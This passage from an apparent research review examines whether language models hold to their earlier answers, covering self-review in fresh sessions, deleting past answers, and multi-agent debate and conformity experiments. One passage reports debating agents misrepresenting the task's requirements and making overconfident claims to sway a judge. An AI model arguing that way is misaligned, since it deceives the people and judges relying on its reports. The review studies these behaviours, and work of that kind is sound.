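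The comparison between the two new-session conditions comes closest to isolating a single factor. Neither condition includes the earlier conversation, but one includes the original request. Reviews without the request scored higher, at 28.6 percent against 23.8 percent, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). This comparison does not test the effect of authorship or of the rest of the conversation.

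The planted errors limit the test in another way. According to Song's logs, the model inserted them in separate sessions after it had written the pieces, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that led to them, and the model had never argued for them. If a visible history leads a model to miss errors because it defends its earlier reasoning, this experiment probably underestimates the benefit of removing that history.

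A better design would change one factor at a time. To test authorship, a researcher could keep the whole conversation and present the finished work either as the model's reply or as a user's message. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also distinguishes between telling a model that it wrote something and placing the text in its earlier turn. To test length, the researcher could add unrelated text to a new session until it was as long as the old one. Filler text made no detectable difference in Ni's experiment, but the experiment used short exam questions. The next section examines a different intervention, removing the history from a conversation that continues.

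### Other reviewers and false alarms

A new session with the same model may also keep missing the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) took all the errors found by either of two reviews and measured the percentage that both had found. This overlap was 52.2 percent for two new-session reviews by Claude and 59.9 percent for a new-session and a same-session review, so changing the session did not noticeably change which errors Claude found. The overlap between Claude in a new session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was lower, at 46.1 percent.

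In the first run, one review by each model together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two new-session reviews by Claude. Much of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair (76 versus 82 of 145 errors). Reviewers from other developers also raised false alarms of their own. Some reported that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data.

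Models from late 2026 still have trouble telling correct work from incorrect work, even when another model wrote it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, with wrong implementations paired with correct ones for the same request. Seven models, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

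Every reviewer rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code. Suppose a reviewer rejects half of all correct code, and so at most 65 percent of wrong code. If 70 of 100 programs are correct, it will reject 35 correct programs and no more than 20 wrong ones. An author that rewrote every rejected program would then rewrite more correct programs than wrong ones.

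## Does removing earlier answers from a conversation improve later ones?

Starting a new session removes the whole conversation, including the user's messages, but a program can instead delete only the model's answers and let the conversation continue. This helps a lot when a user reveals a task bit by bit and the model has answered too early. In ordinary chats, it often lowers quality because people refer back to what the model wrote. Replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary works better in those chats. The gains from deletion show that old answers can mislead a model, but most of these gains have explanations other than the model defending its position.

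### A task revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks that models usually receive in one message across several messages. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the facts one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model could make several attempts.

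All 15 models did worse when the task came in pieces, and their scores fell by an average of 39 percent. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 percent on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent on database queries. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance when they received all the pieces as one list.

The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that the best runs were only 16 percent worse than before, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The transcripts suggest that some runs failed because the models offered full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those solutions when the facts arrived. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much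 as the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Repeating the user's information is one way to improve later answers. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks. For the last three columns, the earlier answers were still in the conversation.

| Model | Original task | All pieces in one list | One piece per message | Same, then a final recap | Recap in every message |
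|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final recap restates every piece in a single message, so the model has the same information as in the second column. GPT-4o-mini still scores 18 points lower with the recap, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Missing information can't explain these gaps, so something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the scores.

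A seventh task suggests that length alone probably doesn't explain the worse results. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything so far at each step. Its earlier translations stayed in view, but neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when given the whole document at once. New sentences add to a translation without changing what came before, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs makes an earlier answer wrong.

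### Real conversations with less history

These were artificial conversations with simulated users. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 real ones, each with five to ten exchanges, and had four models write the replies again. Three were fairly small open models that reason before answering (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the full record with four shorter ones:

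- the user's messages, with "[Response provided]" in place of each answer
- the latest exchange and the new message
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each answer
- the new message alone

The paper's first version tested only three shorter records, and a later revision added the summaries. GPT-5 compared the replies in pairs and judged which was better in quality and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality judgments and agreed with 74.

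Both the summaries and the latest exchange matched the full record on staying on topic for all four models, and on quality for three of the four, often with about an eighth of the text. The user's messages alone matched the full record on quality for only one model, and the new message alone never did. Huang and colleagues use "matched" loosely, applying it even when a shorter record clearly loses if the two margins of error are no more than ten points apart.

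The summaries seem to help by removing detail. In one conversation about training neural networks, a user asked why a certain division helps, and then whether it slows learning in a particular case. The model mostly answered the first question again when it saw the full conversation, but answered the second when it saw the summary instead.

In the main comparison, the earlier answers came from the original chats, so the four models were reading other models' words labeled as the assistant's. The researchers then repeated the test with each model's own answers. For the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models, deleting these answers worked better than keeping them, whereas deleting the original answers had worked equally well or slightly worse. This could mean models rely too heavily on their own words. A simpler explanation is that the original answers were more worth keeping because they came from much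 stronger models, such as GPT-4.

### Carried-over mistakes

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier answers to its later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search for it in GPT-5.2's replies, and it found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies (14.3 percent) and in 59 of 150 conversations. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 continued with the task or assumptions of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something else.

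In one case, a user asks for a function that plots data with UMAP, a method for showing complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 writes code that compares items by Jaccard distance, which suits yes/no labels. Two turns later the user writes "Use TSNE instead", referring to another method for the same purpose. GPT-5.2 rewrites the function but keeps the Jaccard setting. When its earlier answers are hidden, it writes a t-SNE function with standard settings. GPT-5 gave the t-SNE function with the Jaccard setting 3 points for quality and the one with standard settings 8.

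Huang and colleagues say that the setting doesn't work with t-SNE in the Python library scikit-learn. This is doubtful, since t-SNE in scikit-learn accepts any distance available in SciPy's pdist function, including Jaccard, according to the documentation. The setting certainly carried over, but it may have been a sensible choice both times.

A clearer error occurred in an arithmetic problem. John has an 80-foot tree, uses 80 percent of it for 4-foot logs, cuts each log into 5 planks and sells each plank for $1.20. That makes 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it assumed that the trunk was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume in every later turn and arrived at 16.3 logs and $97.80. The assumed width cancels out, so the error came from small slips in the unnecessary volume calculations. With its earlier answers removed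 from the conversation, the model got the correct $96.

Another of the examples hardly fits the idea that models stick to their earlier answers. Four students drink 1.5 quarts of tea each, 16 drink 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts are left, so there were 48 quarts, or 12 gallons, at the start. Given only the first four students, GPT-5.2 answered 4 gallons, which was correct at that point. When the user added the other 16, it calculated 32 + 10 = 42 quarts and answered 10.5 gallons, leaving out the first group's 6 quarts, which it had counted in its previous answer. Hiding that answer led it to count both groups, perhaps because it then had to work through all the user's facts again.

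Across 103 such arithmetic problems, taken from the collection by Laban and colleagues, deleting past answers restored part of the lost accuracy.

To test whether a conversation's length alone causes pollution, Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's past answers with random Wikipedia text or random code of equal length. They did this for the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, and Claude Haiku found no pollution in any of the new replies. This result was almost guaranteed, because a reply counts as polluted only if it repeats something harmful from an earlier answer, and the random text contained nothing relevant to repeat. The researchers also don't report how many of the 96 replies would have been free of pollution if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original answers in view. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologized for "my earlier replies", which it called garbage,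 evidently treating the random text as its own because it appeared where its answers had been.

### Rebuilding the conversation

Deleting every answer also deletes the useful ones. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests a more selective approach, in which a second model, the analyzer, edits the conversation before the assistant replies. The analyzer first describes what the user wants, based only on the user's messages, and then notes what is right and wrong in the assistant's past work by comparing it with that description. The Augment version adds this analysis to the full conversation. Reset replaces the conversation with the description and the approved work, followed by the user's latest message. Gated Reset does the same but leaves the first turn or two alone and allows at most three resets.

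The researchers took conversations in which the user reveals a task in pieces and regenerated only the last reply, so every condition started from the same history. GPT-5-mini served as both assistant and analyzer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the assistant reads | Arithmetic | Code | Database | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
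| User's messages only | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| User's pieces joined in one message | 80.0 | 68.4 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| Full conversation plus analysis (Augment) | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| Rebuilt conversation (Gated Reset) | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

The gains look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers chose problems the model had usually failed when it saw the full conversation. On a complete set of 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini got 56.1 percent right with the full conversation, 69.2 percent with only the user's messages, and 75.7 percent with Reset.

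A larger test with three other models compared Reset with the full conversation 1,668 times. Reset turned 350 failures into successes and 93 successes into failures. The models got about 57 percent right with the full conversation, so Reset corrected roughly half of the wrong answers and spoiled roughly a tenth of the right ones. Some of these changes would happen on any second attempt.

The arithmetic gains came from notes that gave away the answer. In the larger test, 47 percent of the analyzer's notes on arithmetic problems contained the answer, and Reset brought no improvement on the remaining problems. The notes on code and database problems almost never contained the answer, and the gains on those problems remained.

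Comparing Augment with the resets shows the effect of keeping the old conversation when the analysis is the same. On code and database problems, the two reset versions scored between 5 and 16 points higher than Augment, which suggests that the old answers made the model more likely to repeat its mistakes even after the analysis had pointed them out. These figures come from single runs, except those for Gated Reset, which the researchers ran three times.

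Summarizing the conversation did not help GPT-5.4-mini on the database problems. It scored between 47.7 and 53.3 percent when a model had condensed the conversation faithfully, without looking for errors, compared with 56.1 percent with the full conversation. None of 340 such summaries flagged a mistake. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on real chats, since a summary can remove distracting detail, but a faithful one also preserves any misunderstanding the assistant has of the task.

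### Is the model defending its answer?

Removing an answer, like starting a new session, hides a position the model has taken, but it also shortens the context and drops false assumptions.

Length explains little in these experiments. The translation task had no penalty, and the faithful summaries shortened the context without improving the answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tested removing single passages from the assistant's past replies. Most passages made little difference, but a few had a large effect. Removing one raised accuracy by an average of only 2 points across the 111 tested. For 16 of them, accuracy rose or fell by at least 25 points, while chance would produce about nine changes that large.

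That leaves false assumptions and commitment as possible explanations. The best evidence for separating them comes from a version of the analyzer that could see the assistant's answers while it worked out what the user wanted. This analyzer had no answer of its own to defend, but the assistant's accuracy with the analysis fell from 80 to 40 percent on arithmetic, from 53 to 11 percent on code and from 32 to 8 percent on databases. On arithmetic and code, this was worse than having no analysis at all. Telling the analyzer to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem. These were single runs on small sets of problems, and the analyzer was the same model as the assistant, so it may have found the assistant's reasoning unusually convincing. Still, false assumptions can mislead a model that has no commitment to them.

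Removing older turns also improved accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where the model had no answer to defend.

The models in these conversations also had less reason to reconsider than the models in the commitment experiments. An answer based on half the facts may be reasonable when the model gives it, and the user then adds another fact without saying that the answer was wrong. The model has to infer that from the new fact. If it fails to, it will keep its answer, just as a model that defends its earlier answers would.

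None of the three papers reports a test in which the premature answer appears in the user's message instead of the model's, so they can't show whether the assumption does more harm because the model wrote it.

### When the next request needs the old answer

Hiding an answer makes some requests impossible to fulfill. If a user writes "make the second sentence shorter", the sentence exists only in the model's reply. A request to use Python instead of Java is easier, because the model can usually start again from the user's original description. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 percent of later messages in their real conversations were new requests that made sense alone. Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1 percent referred back without such feedback. Seeing past answers made little difference to replies to the new requests but usually improved replies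 to both kinds of follow-up. But the replies written without past answers still won about 40 percent of the follow-up comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30 percent for GPT-5.2.

A judge may not notice that a model can't see an earlier answer it needs. One user asked about functions in Python and then wrote "Reflect on your response". When Qwen3-4B could see the full conversation, it wrote another tutorial. When its earlier response was hidden, it wrote something that sounded like a reflection on it. GPT-5, the judge, gave the tutorial 3 points and the supposed reflection 7.

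Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether to keep the past answers. It uses the length of the conversation, the type of request, and numerical representations of the new message and the history. From these it estimates the probability $\hat{P}_i$ that GPT-5 would prefer the reply written with past answers in view, and subtracts a charge for their length:

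$$S_i = \hat{P}_i - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the length of the past answers at turn $i$, $\bar{l}$ is the average length, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. The program keeps the answers if $S_i$ reaches a chosen threshold. For GPT-5.2, this preserved over 99 percent of the performance of always keeping them, while using 87 percent as many tokens.

The classifier predicts the judge's preference only weakly, with an F1 score of 0.61, and no single feature had a statistically reliable effect. It can still save tokens because many replies are about equally good with or without the earlier answers, and the researchers counted ties as a reason to omit them. It did not learn to recognize wrong answers, so it is mainly a way to reduce token use.

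Deletion does the most damage when the model uses tools, since the results of its actions may appear only in its own part of the conversation. In a simulated telephone helpline, the assistant runs checks on a customer's line and acts on what it finds. Three models in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* solved 68 to 79 percent of these problems with the full conversation. With the assistant's messages removed, they solved none in 170 attempts, because they kept repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps. With Gated Reset, they solved 58 to 72 percent, which was no improvement over keeping the full conversation.

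In ordinary chats, GPT-5-mini picked replies written from the rebuilt conversations over those written from the full record or from the user's messages alone in 72 to 92 percent of comparisons. In one check, however, three other judges picked the replies written from the user's messages alone over those written after a Reset. The analyzer's weakness is that it discards the good parts of an answer along with the bad. Reset kept 5 of the 66 passages from past replies that the researchers could trace, and none of the passages that had been helping the model. Anything else useful in the old answers is lost unless the analyzer restates it in its own words.

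## Do agents in a debate hold to their answers or give way?

Agents in a debate often give up a right answer when their peers disagree, yet many wrong answers remain after the discussion. A debater told to defend one side usually grows more confident of winning as the debate goes on. One early argument for debate was that a model working alone might never change its first answer.

### Debate as a cure for a stuck model

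In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it can't produce new ideas by reflecting, even if the answer is wrong. They called this problem "Degeneration-of-Thought". One of their questions is how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The ratio of the circumferences gives three turns, and going around the larger circle adds one, so the answer is four. The model answered three and was still confident in that answer after reflecting.

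Their remedy used two debaters, with the second prompted to disagree with the first, and a judge that chose an answer. On 200 questions designed to invite a wrong first guess, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 percent alone, 27.5 percent with reflection, 29.5 percent when the most common of several independent answers was used, and 37.0 percent with debate.

The gain doesn't show that debate makes a model change its mind, because the judge can pick the better answer without either debater giving way. Liang, He and colleagues counted how often successive answers disagreed over five rounds, and found little disagreement when the model reflected alone. In reflection, this count measures how often a model departs from its own last answer, but in debate it measures how often one debater opposes the other, which the prompt requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still repeats the argument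 that debate overcomes a model's tendency to stick to its answer.

### Right answers lost in discussion

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tracked agents' answers from round to round. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three. The agents answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The prompt presented the other agents' solutions as "additional advice", the wording that Du and colleagues had used to make agents more stubborn.

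The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the discussion for six of the groups. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Grade school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
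| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups and three sets of questions, discussion made the vote worse in 21 cases and better in 9. The average change was −3.4 points on both common sense and MMLU, and +0.3 on math. Many of the individual changes are no larger than the standard errors, which are mostly around 2 points.

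Most wrong answers stayed wrong. More answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this imbalance was worse in the second round of discussion than in the first. These counts show that discussion lowered accuracy, but they don't show that agents gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right at the start. If agents abandon 10 percent of the right answers and correct 20 percent of the wrong ones, they lose 7 or 8 right answers and gain only 5.

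An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of its two peers shared it, and less likely when more of them did. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. This behavior varied by model and task, and on grade school math, Llama abandoned right answers much more often than the other two models. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern. If both peers get a question wrong, it is probably hard, and the third agent may be unsure of its right answer. An agent that can't tell who is right also has reason to give some weight to two peers who disagree with it.

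To discourage agents from agreeing for the sake of it, the researchers told them they would score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and should maximize their score. This didn't reduce how often agents changed right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they did so more often. One possible reason is that the score doesn't help an agent work out which answer is right. An agent that believes its peers are more likely to be right will still follow them.

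### Changes that would have happened anyway

Some agents would have changed their answers without hearing from anyone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this by having GPT-4o reconsider its answers to exam questions under three conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model changed 46.9 percent of its answers after seeing only its peers' answers. This was 7 to 10 points more than when it reconsidered alone. Seeing the reasoning as well added about 4 points. Of the 2,436 answers that changed after the model saw its peers' answers, 55.1 percent also changed when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

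Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the model kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. The model switched in 29.3 percent of the cases where it had kept its answer when alone. Some of these switches may still be due to chance, because a model that keeps its answer on one attempt might change it on another. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, answers from three identical first attempts differed in 22.4 percent of comparisons.

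GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers on MMLU-Pro when it reconsidered alone, so the early worry doesn't describe it well, although many of those changes may not have been improvements. A debate experiment that doesn't also test the model reconsidering alone will overestimate how many changes the peers caused.

### With the majority or against it

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents had to deduce each player's role from the players' statements. Most teams had three agents, running on models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent first assigned all the roles on its own. The agents then discussed one player at a time, and after each discussion, each agent decided whether to revise that player's role.

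When an agent started in a majority that had the right role, it ended with the right role more than 97 percent of the time, whichever model it ran on. When it started in a majority that had the wrong role, it ended with the right role 34.4 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0 percent on GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6 percent on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures to majority pressure, but the experiment can't separate that from two other possible causes. An agent in a wrong majority has also given the wrong answer itself, so commitment and conformity would both lead it to keep that answer. It may also be unable to solve the puzzle.

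Agents in the minority kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Wu and colleagues call this a bias toward the agent's initial stance. It is the clearest sign in their experiment that agents hold to their answers, because an agent that had misjudged a role could have joined the majority. But such an agent may also be less able to follow the deduction that would correct the mistake.

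They also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed well-rated arguments, whether their own or a peer's, ended with the right role more than 90 percent of the time. With one exception, agents that didn't follow such arguments ended with the right role less than 55 percent of the time. This fits the view that following sound arguments leads to corrections, but the evidence is partly circular because an argument for the right role is more likely to be rated highly.

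With debate, the share of agents that solved a whole puzzle rose from 35.3 to 77.1 percent with four players, and from 22.7 to 44.9 percent with eight. Some of that gain may have come from discussing each player separately, which gave the agents another pass through the puzzle. None of the controlled comparisons had an agent make that pass alone. Still, debate may work better for logic than for common sense, because an agent can check a deduction step by step instead of relying on which answer its peers prefer.

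### Friendly and hostile instructions

Newer models seem to hold to their answers much more firmly in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), though the questions had no right answers. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions, including whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Some groups used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and others combined one of these with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. At each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone.

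The tone had a large effect on how often the agents said they agreed. They reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. But they rarely changed their answers. In two-agent debates, an agent changed its answer in 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns, and across all debates, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of last recorded answers matched the initial ones.

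These rates were low partly because the agents often had little to disagree about. Even without an instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement in 65 to 92 percent of replies. Qian therefore ran another test, privately instructing one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The other agent changed its answer in 7.7 percent of these cases, compared with 6.4 percent when the same debates continued normally. On a question of opinion, keeping an answer under such pressure isn't necessarily a mistake.

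Qian also measured the probability that the two open models assigned to their own answers. Before stating an answer, Qwen assigned a probability of 45.9 percent to the option it would later choose. By its next turn in the debate, that probability had risen to 93.0 percent. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7 to 98.7 percent.

Commitment may not fully explain this large difference, because two other things changed between the measurements. The second prompt also included the other agent's initial answer, which may have agreed with the model's own. The models had also reasoned before choosing an answer, whereas Qian turned reasoning off for both measurements, so the first may show only what the model would have guessed without reasoning.

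### Debaters with an assigned side

In some debates, the prompt assigns each agent a position to defend. An agent that defends it may just be following instructions, so these debates provide little evidence about whether agents hold to answers they chose themselves. They can still show how opposing arguments affect an agent's confidence.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 percent. The table gives the average stated chances for debates between different models and for three kinds of debate between copies of the same model.

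| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, each sees the other's estimates | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen say that it is logically impossible for both sides to have a chance of winning above 75 percent. That would be true if both debaters had the same information, but each had read its own latest speech and not its opponent's, so both could have grounds for optimism in a particular debate. The averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so well-calibrated estimates would average 50 percent over many debates.

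A debater may also expect to win with a weak case if it thinks it argues well, so its estimate of its chance of winning doesn't measure its confidence that the motion is right. The rise in that estimate could come partly from rereading its own speeches, since by the end it had read three of its own and two of its opponent's. Asking an agent with no assigned side to read the same speeches would help show how much the role contributes.

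The estimates hardly changed when the opponent could see them, so there is no sign that an audience makes debaters more confident, though the opponent could read all the speeches in every version. When a prompt asked debaters to consider why the other side might win, their estimates rose less, by about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1 percent.

Assigning sides to debaters can also make the final decision worse. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of agents on finding errors in GPT-4's work, scored with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone 77.3, averaged over ten runs. When the two argued opposing sides, the score fell to 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 71.0 with Llama as the judge. In the transcripts, debaters misrepresented the task's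 requirements and made overconfident claims to win over the judge.

Debates aimed at consensus did better, at 82.1 and 82.4 for the same pair, but the agents repeated each other's arguments and settled many disagreements with little regard for who was right. When GPT-4o-mini debated the weaker Mistral Small, the score fell to 76.9, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Chen, Niu and colleagues report that the stronger agent gives up correct judgments to reach agreement.

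They then told the agents to work together by quoting evidence, adding missing points, conceding correct ones and looking for weaknesses in their own claims. This improved on consensus debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points across four pairings, though GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small still did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

Chen, Niu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for collaboration. If debaters care only about winning, they may settle into making arguments that give the judge no information about the right answer, so competition can't guarantee an improvement. But they rank the three kinds of debate by comparing the worst possible outcome of competition with the best possible outcomes of consensus and collaboration, which doesn't prove that competition is worse in general.

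### Why agents can be both firm and easily swayed

An agent in a debate usually reads its own answer together with its peers' answers. Seeing its own answer can make it less likely to change, while disagreement makes it more likely to, and the outcome depends on which influence is stronger. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was much less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, but it still gave opposing advice too much weight.

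The weights that Choi and colleagues use to describe an agent's beliefs can show how these influences combine. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent divides 10 units of weight among the possible answers. Seeing its own earlier answer adds 3 units to that answer, and each opposing peer adds 4 units to a single rival answer. The table shows the agent's chance of keeping its answer.

| Opposing peers | Starts with 6 of 10 units: answer hidden | Answer visible | Starts with 9 of 10 units: answer hidden | Answer visible |
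|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 53% | 64% | 71% |
| Two | 33% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Three | 27% | 36% | 41% | 48% |

In every row, seeing its own answer makes the agent 6 to 10 points more likely to keep it. The less confident agent still usually gives way to two opponents, and the confident one gives way to three slightly more than half the time. A researcher who saw only the results with the answer visible might conclude that the agents had no commitment to their answers. None of the debate experiments above compares the same debate with and without the agent's own earlier answer, so how often their agents change answers can't measure the commitment effect.

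Whether an agent holds to its answer or gives way also depends on the model. In the latitude experiment, seeing its earlier answer made GPT-4o only slightly less likely to change it when contradicted, but made o1-preview much less likely to do so. A confident agent may keep a wrong answer even when several peers disagree, and a less confident one may drop a right answer after one objection.

Peers who agree with the agent also add weight to its answer. In the example, an ally that shares the agent's mistake adds 4 units of weight to the wrong answer, and the agent's own visible answer adds 3. Hiding only the agent's own answer would leave 4 of those 7 units in place.

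## Does debate improve when authorship is hidden or wrong answers are masked?

Anonymization keeps every answer in a debate but hides who gave it. Memory masking removes answers that seem wrong before the next round. In the main test of anonymization, agents became much less likely to adopt a peer's answer, but final accuracy stayed about the same. Masking helped one mathematics model considerably but helped most other models only a little. For the two mathematics models in the masking test, a plain vote usually did better than debate with or without masking.

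### Following a peer or repeating oneself

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the same model. Each copy read its own last answer and one peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured conformity (how often the copy adopted the peer's answer) and obstinacy (how often it repeated its own). These rates need not add up to 100 percent because the copy can switch to a third answer, as Llama-3.1-8B did in about 40 percent of disagreements on grade school math.

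With the belief weights from the first section, subtracting obstinacy from conformity gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_j - w_i)}{T}$$

The first bracket is the belief term, which compares how much the agent favored each answer before reading anything. The second is the identity term, which compares the weight the agent gives to a peer's statement ($w_j$) with the weight it gives to its own ($w_i$). $T$ is the sum of all weights after reading.

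Suppose an agent starts with 6 units on its own answer, 3 on the peer's and 1 on everything else. Its own answer then gains 1 unit and the peer's gains 5, so $T$ is 16. Conformity is 8/16, obstinacy is 7/16, and the gap is +1/16. The agent is slightly more likely to follow the peer than to keep its own answer, although its own answer started with twice as many units. If both answers gained 3 units instead, the gap would be −3/16, and the agent would usually keep its answer.

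An agent can give its own answer a different weight only if it knows which answer that is. Removing the labels should therefore make $w_i$ and $w_j$ equal and cancel the identity term. The belief term should also average out between copies of one model, because when one copy says A and another says B, either copy was equally likely to be the one that said A. Over many disagreements, the gap without labels should be close to zero.

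Choi and colleagues define the identity bias coefficient as the gap with labels minus the gap without them. In the example it is 1/16 − (−3/16), or 0.25. A positive coefficient means that the labels push the agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative one toward its own.

### The effect of removing the labels

The table shows the gap between conformity and obstinacy in the first round of debate, with labels and then without.

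| Model | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (MMLU) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Grade school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
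| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, and the one on medicine was only −0.015. The largest change was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and repeated its own in 19.2 percent. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent.

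The gaps near zero confirm that the labels are gone, but they can't show whether agents now respond to the content of the arguments, though Choi and colleagues take them as a sign of this. In an anonymized debate between copies, the same model wrote both answers, and nothing in the prompt shows the agent which one it gave. On average, it must therefore pick its own answer as often as the other one, even if it picks at random.

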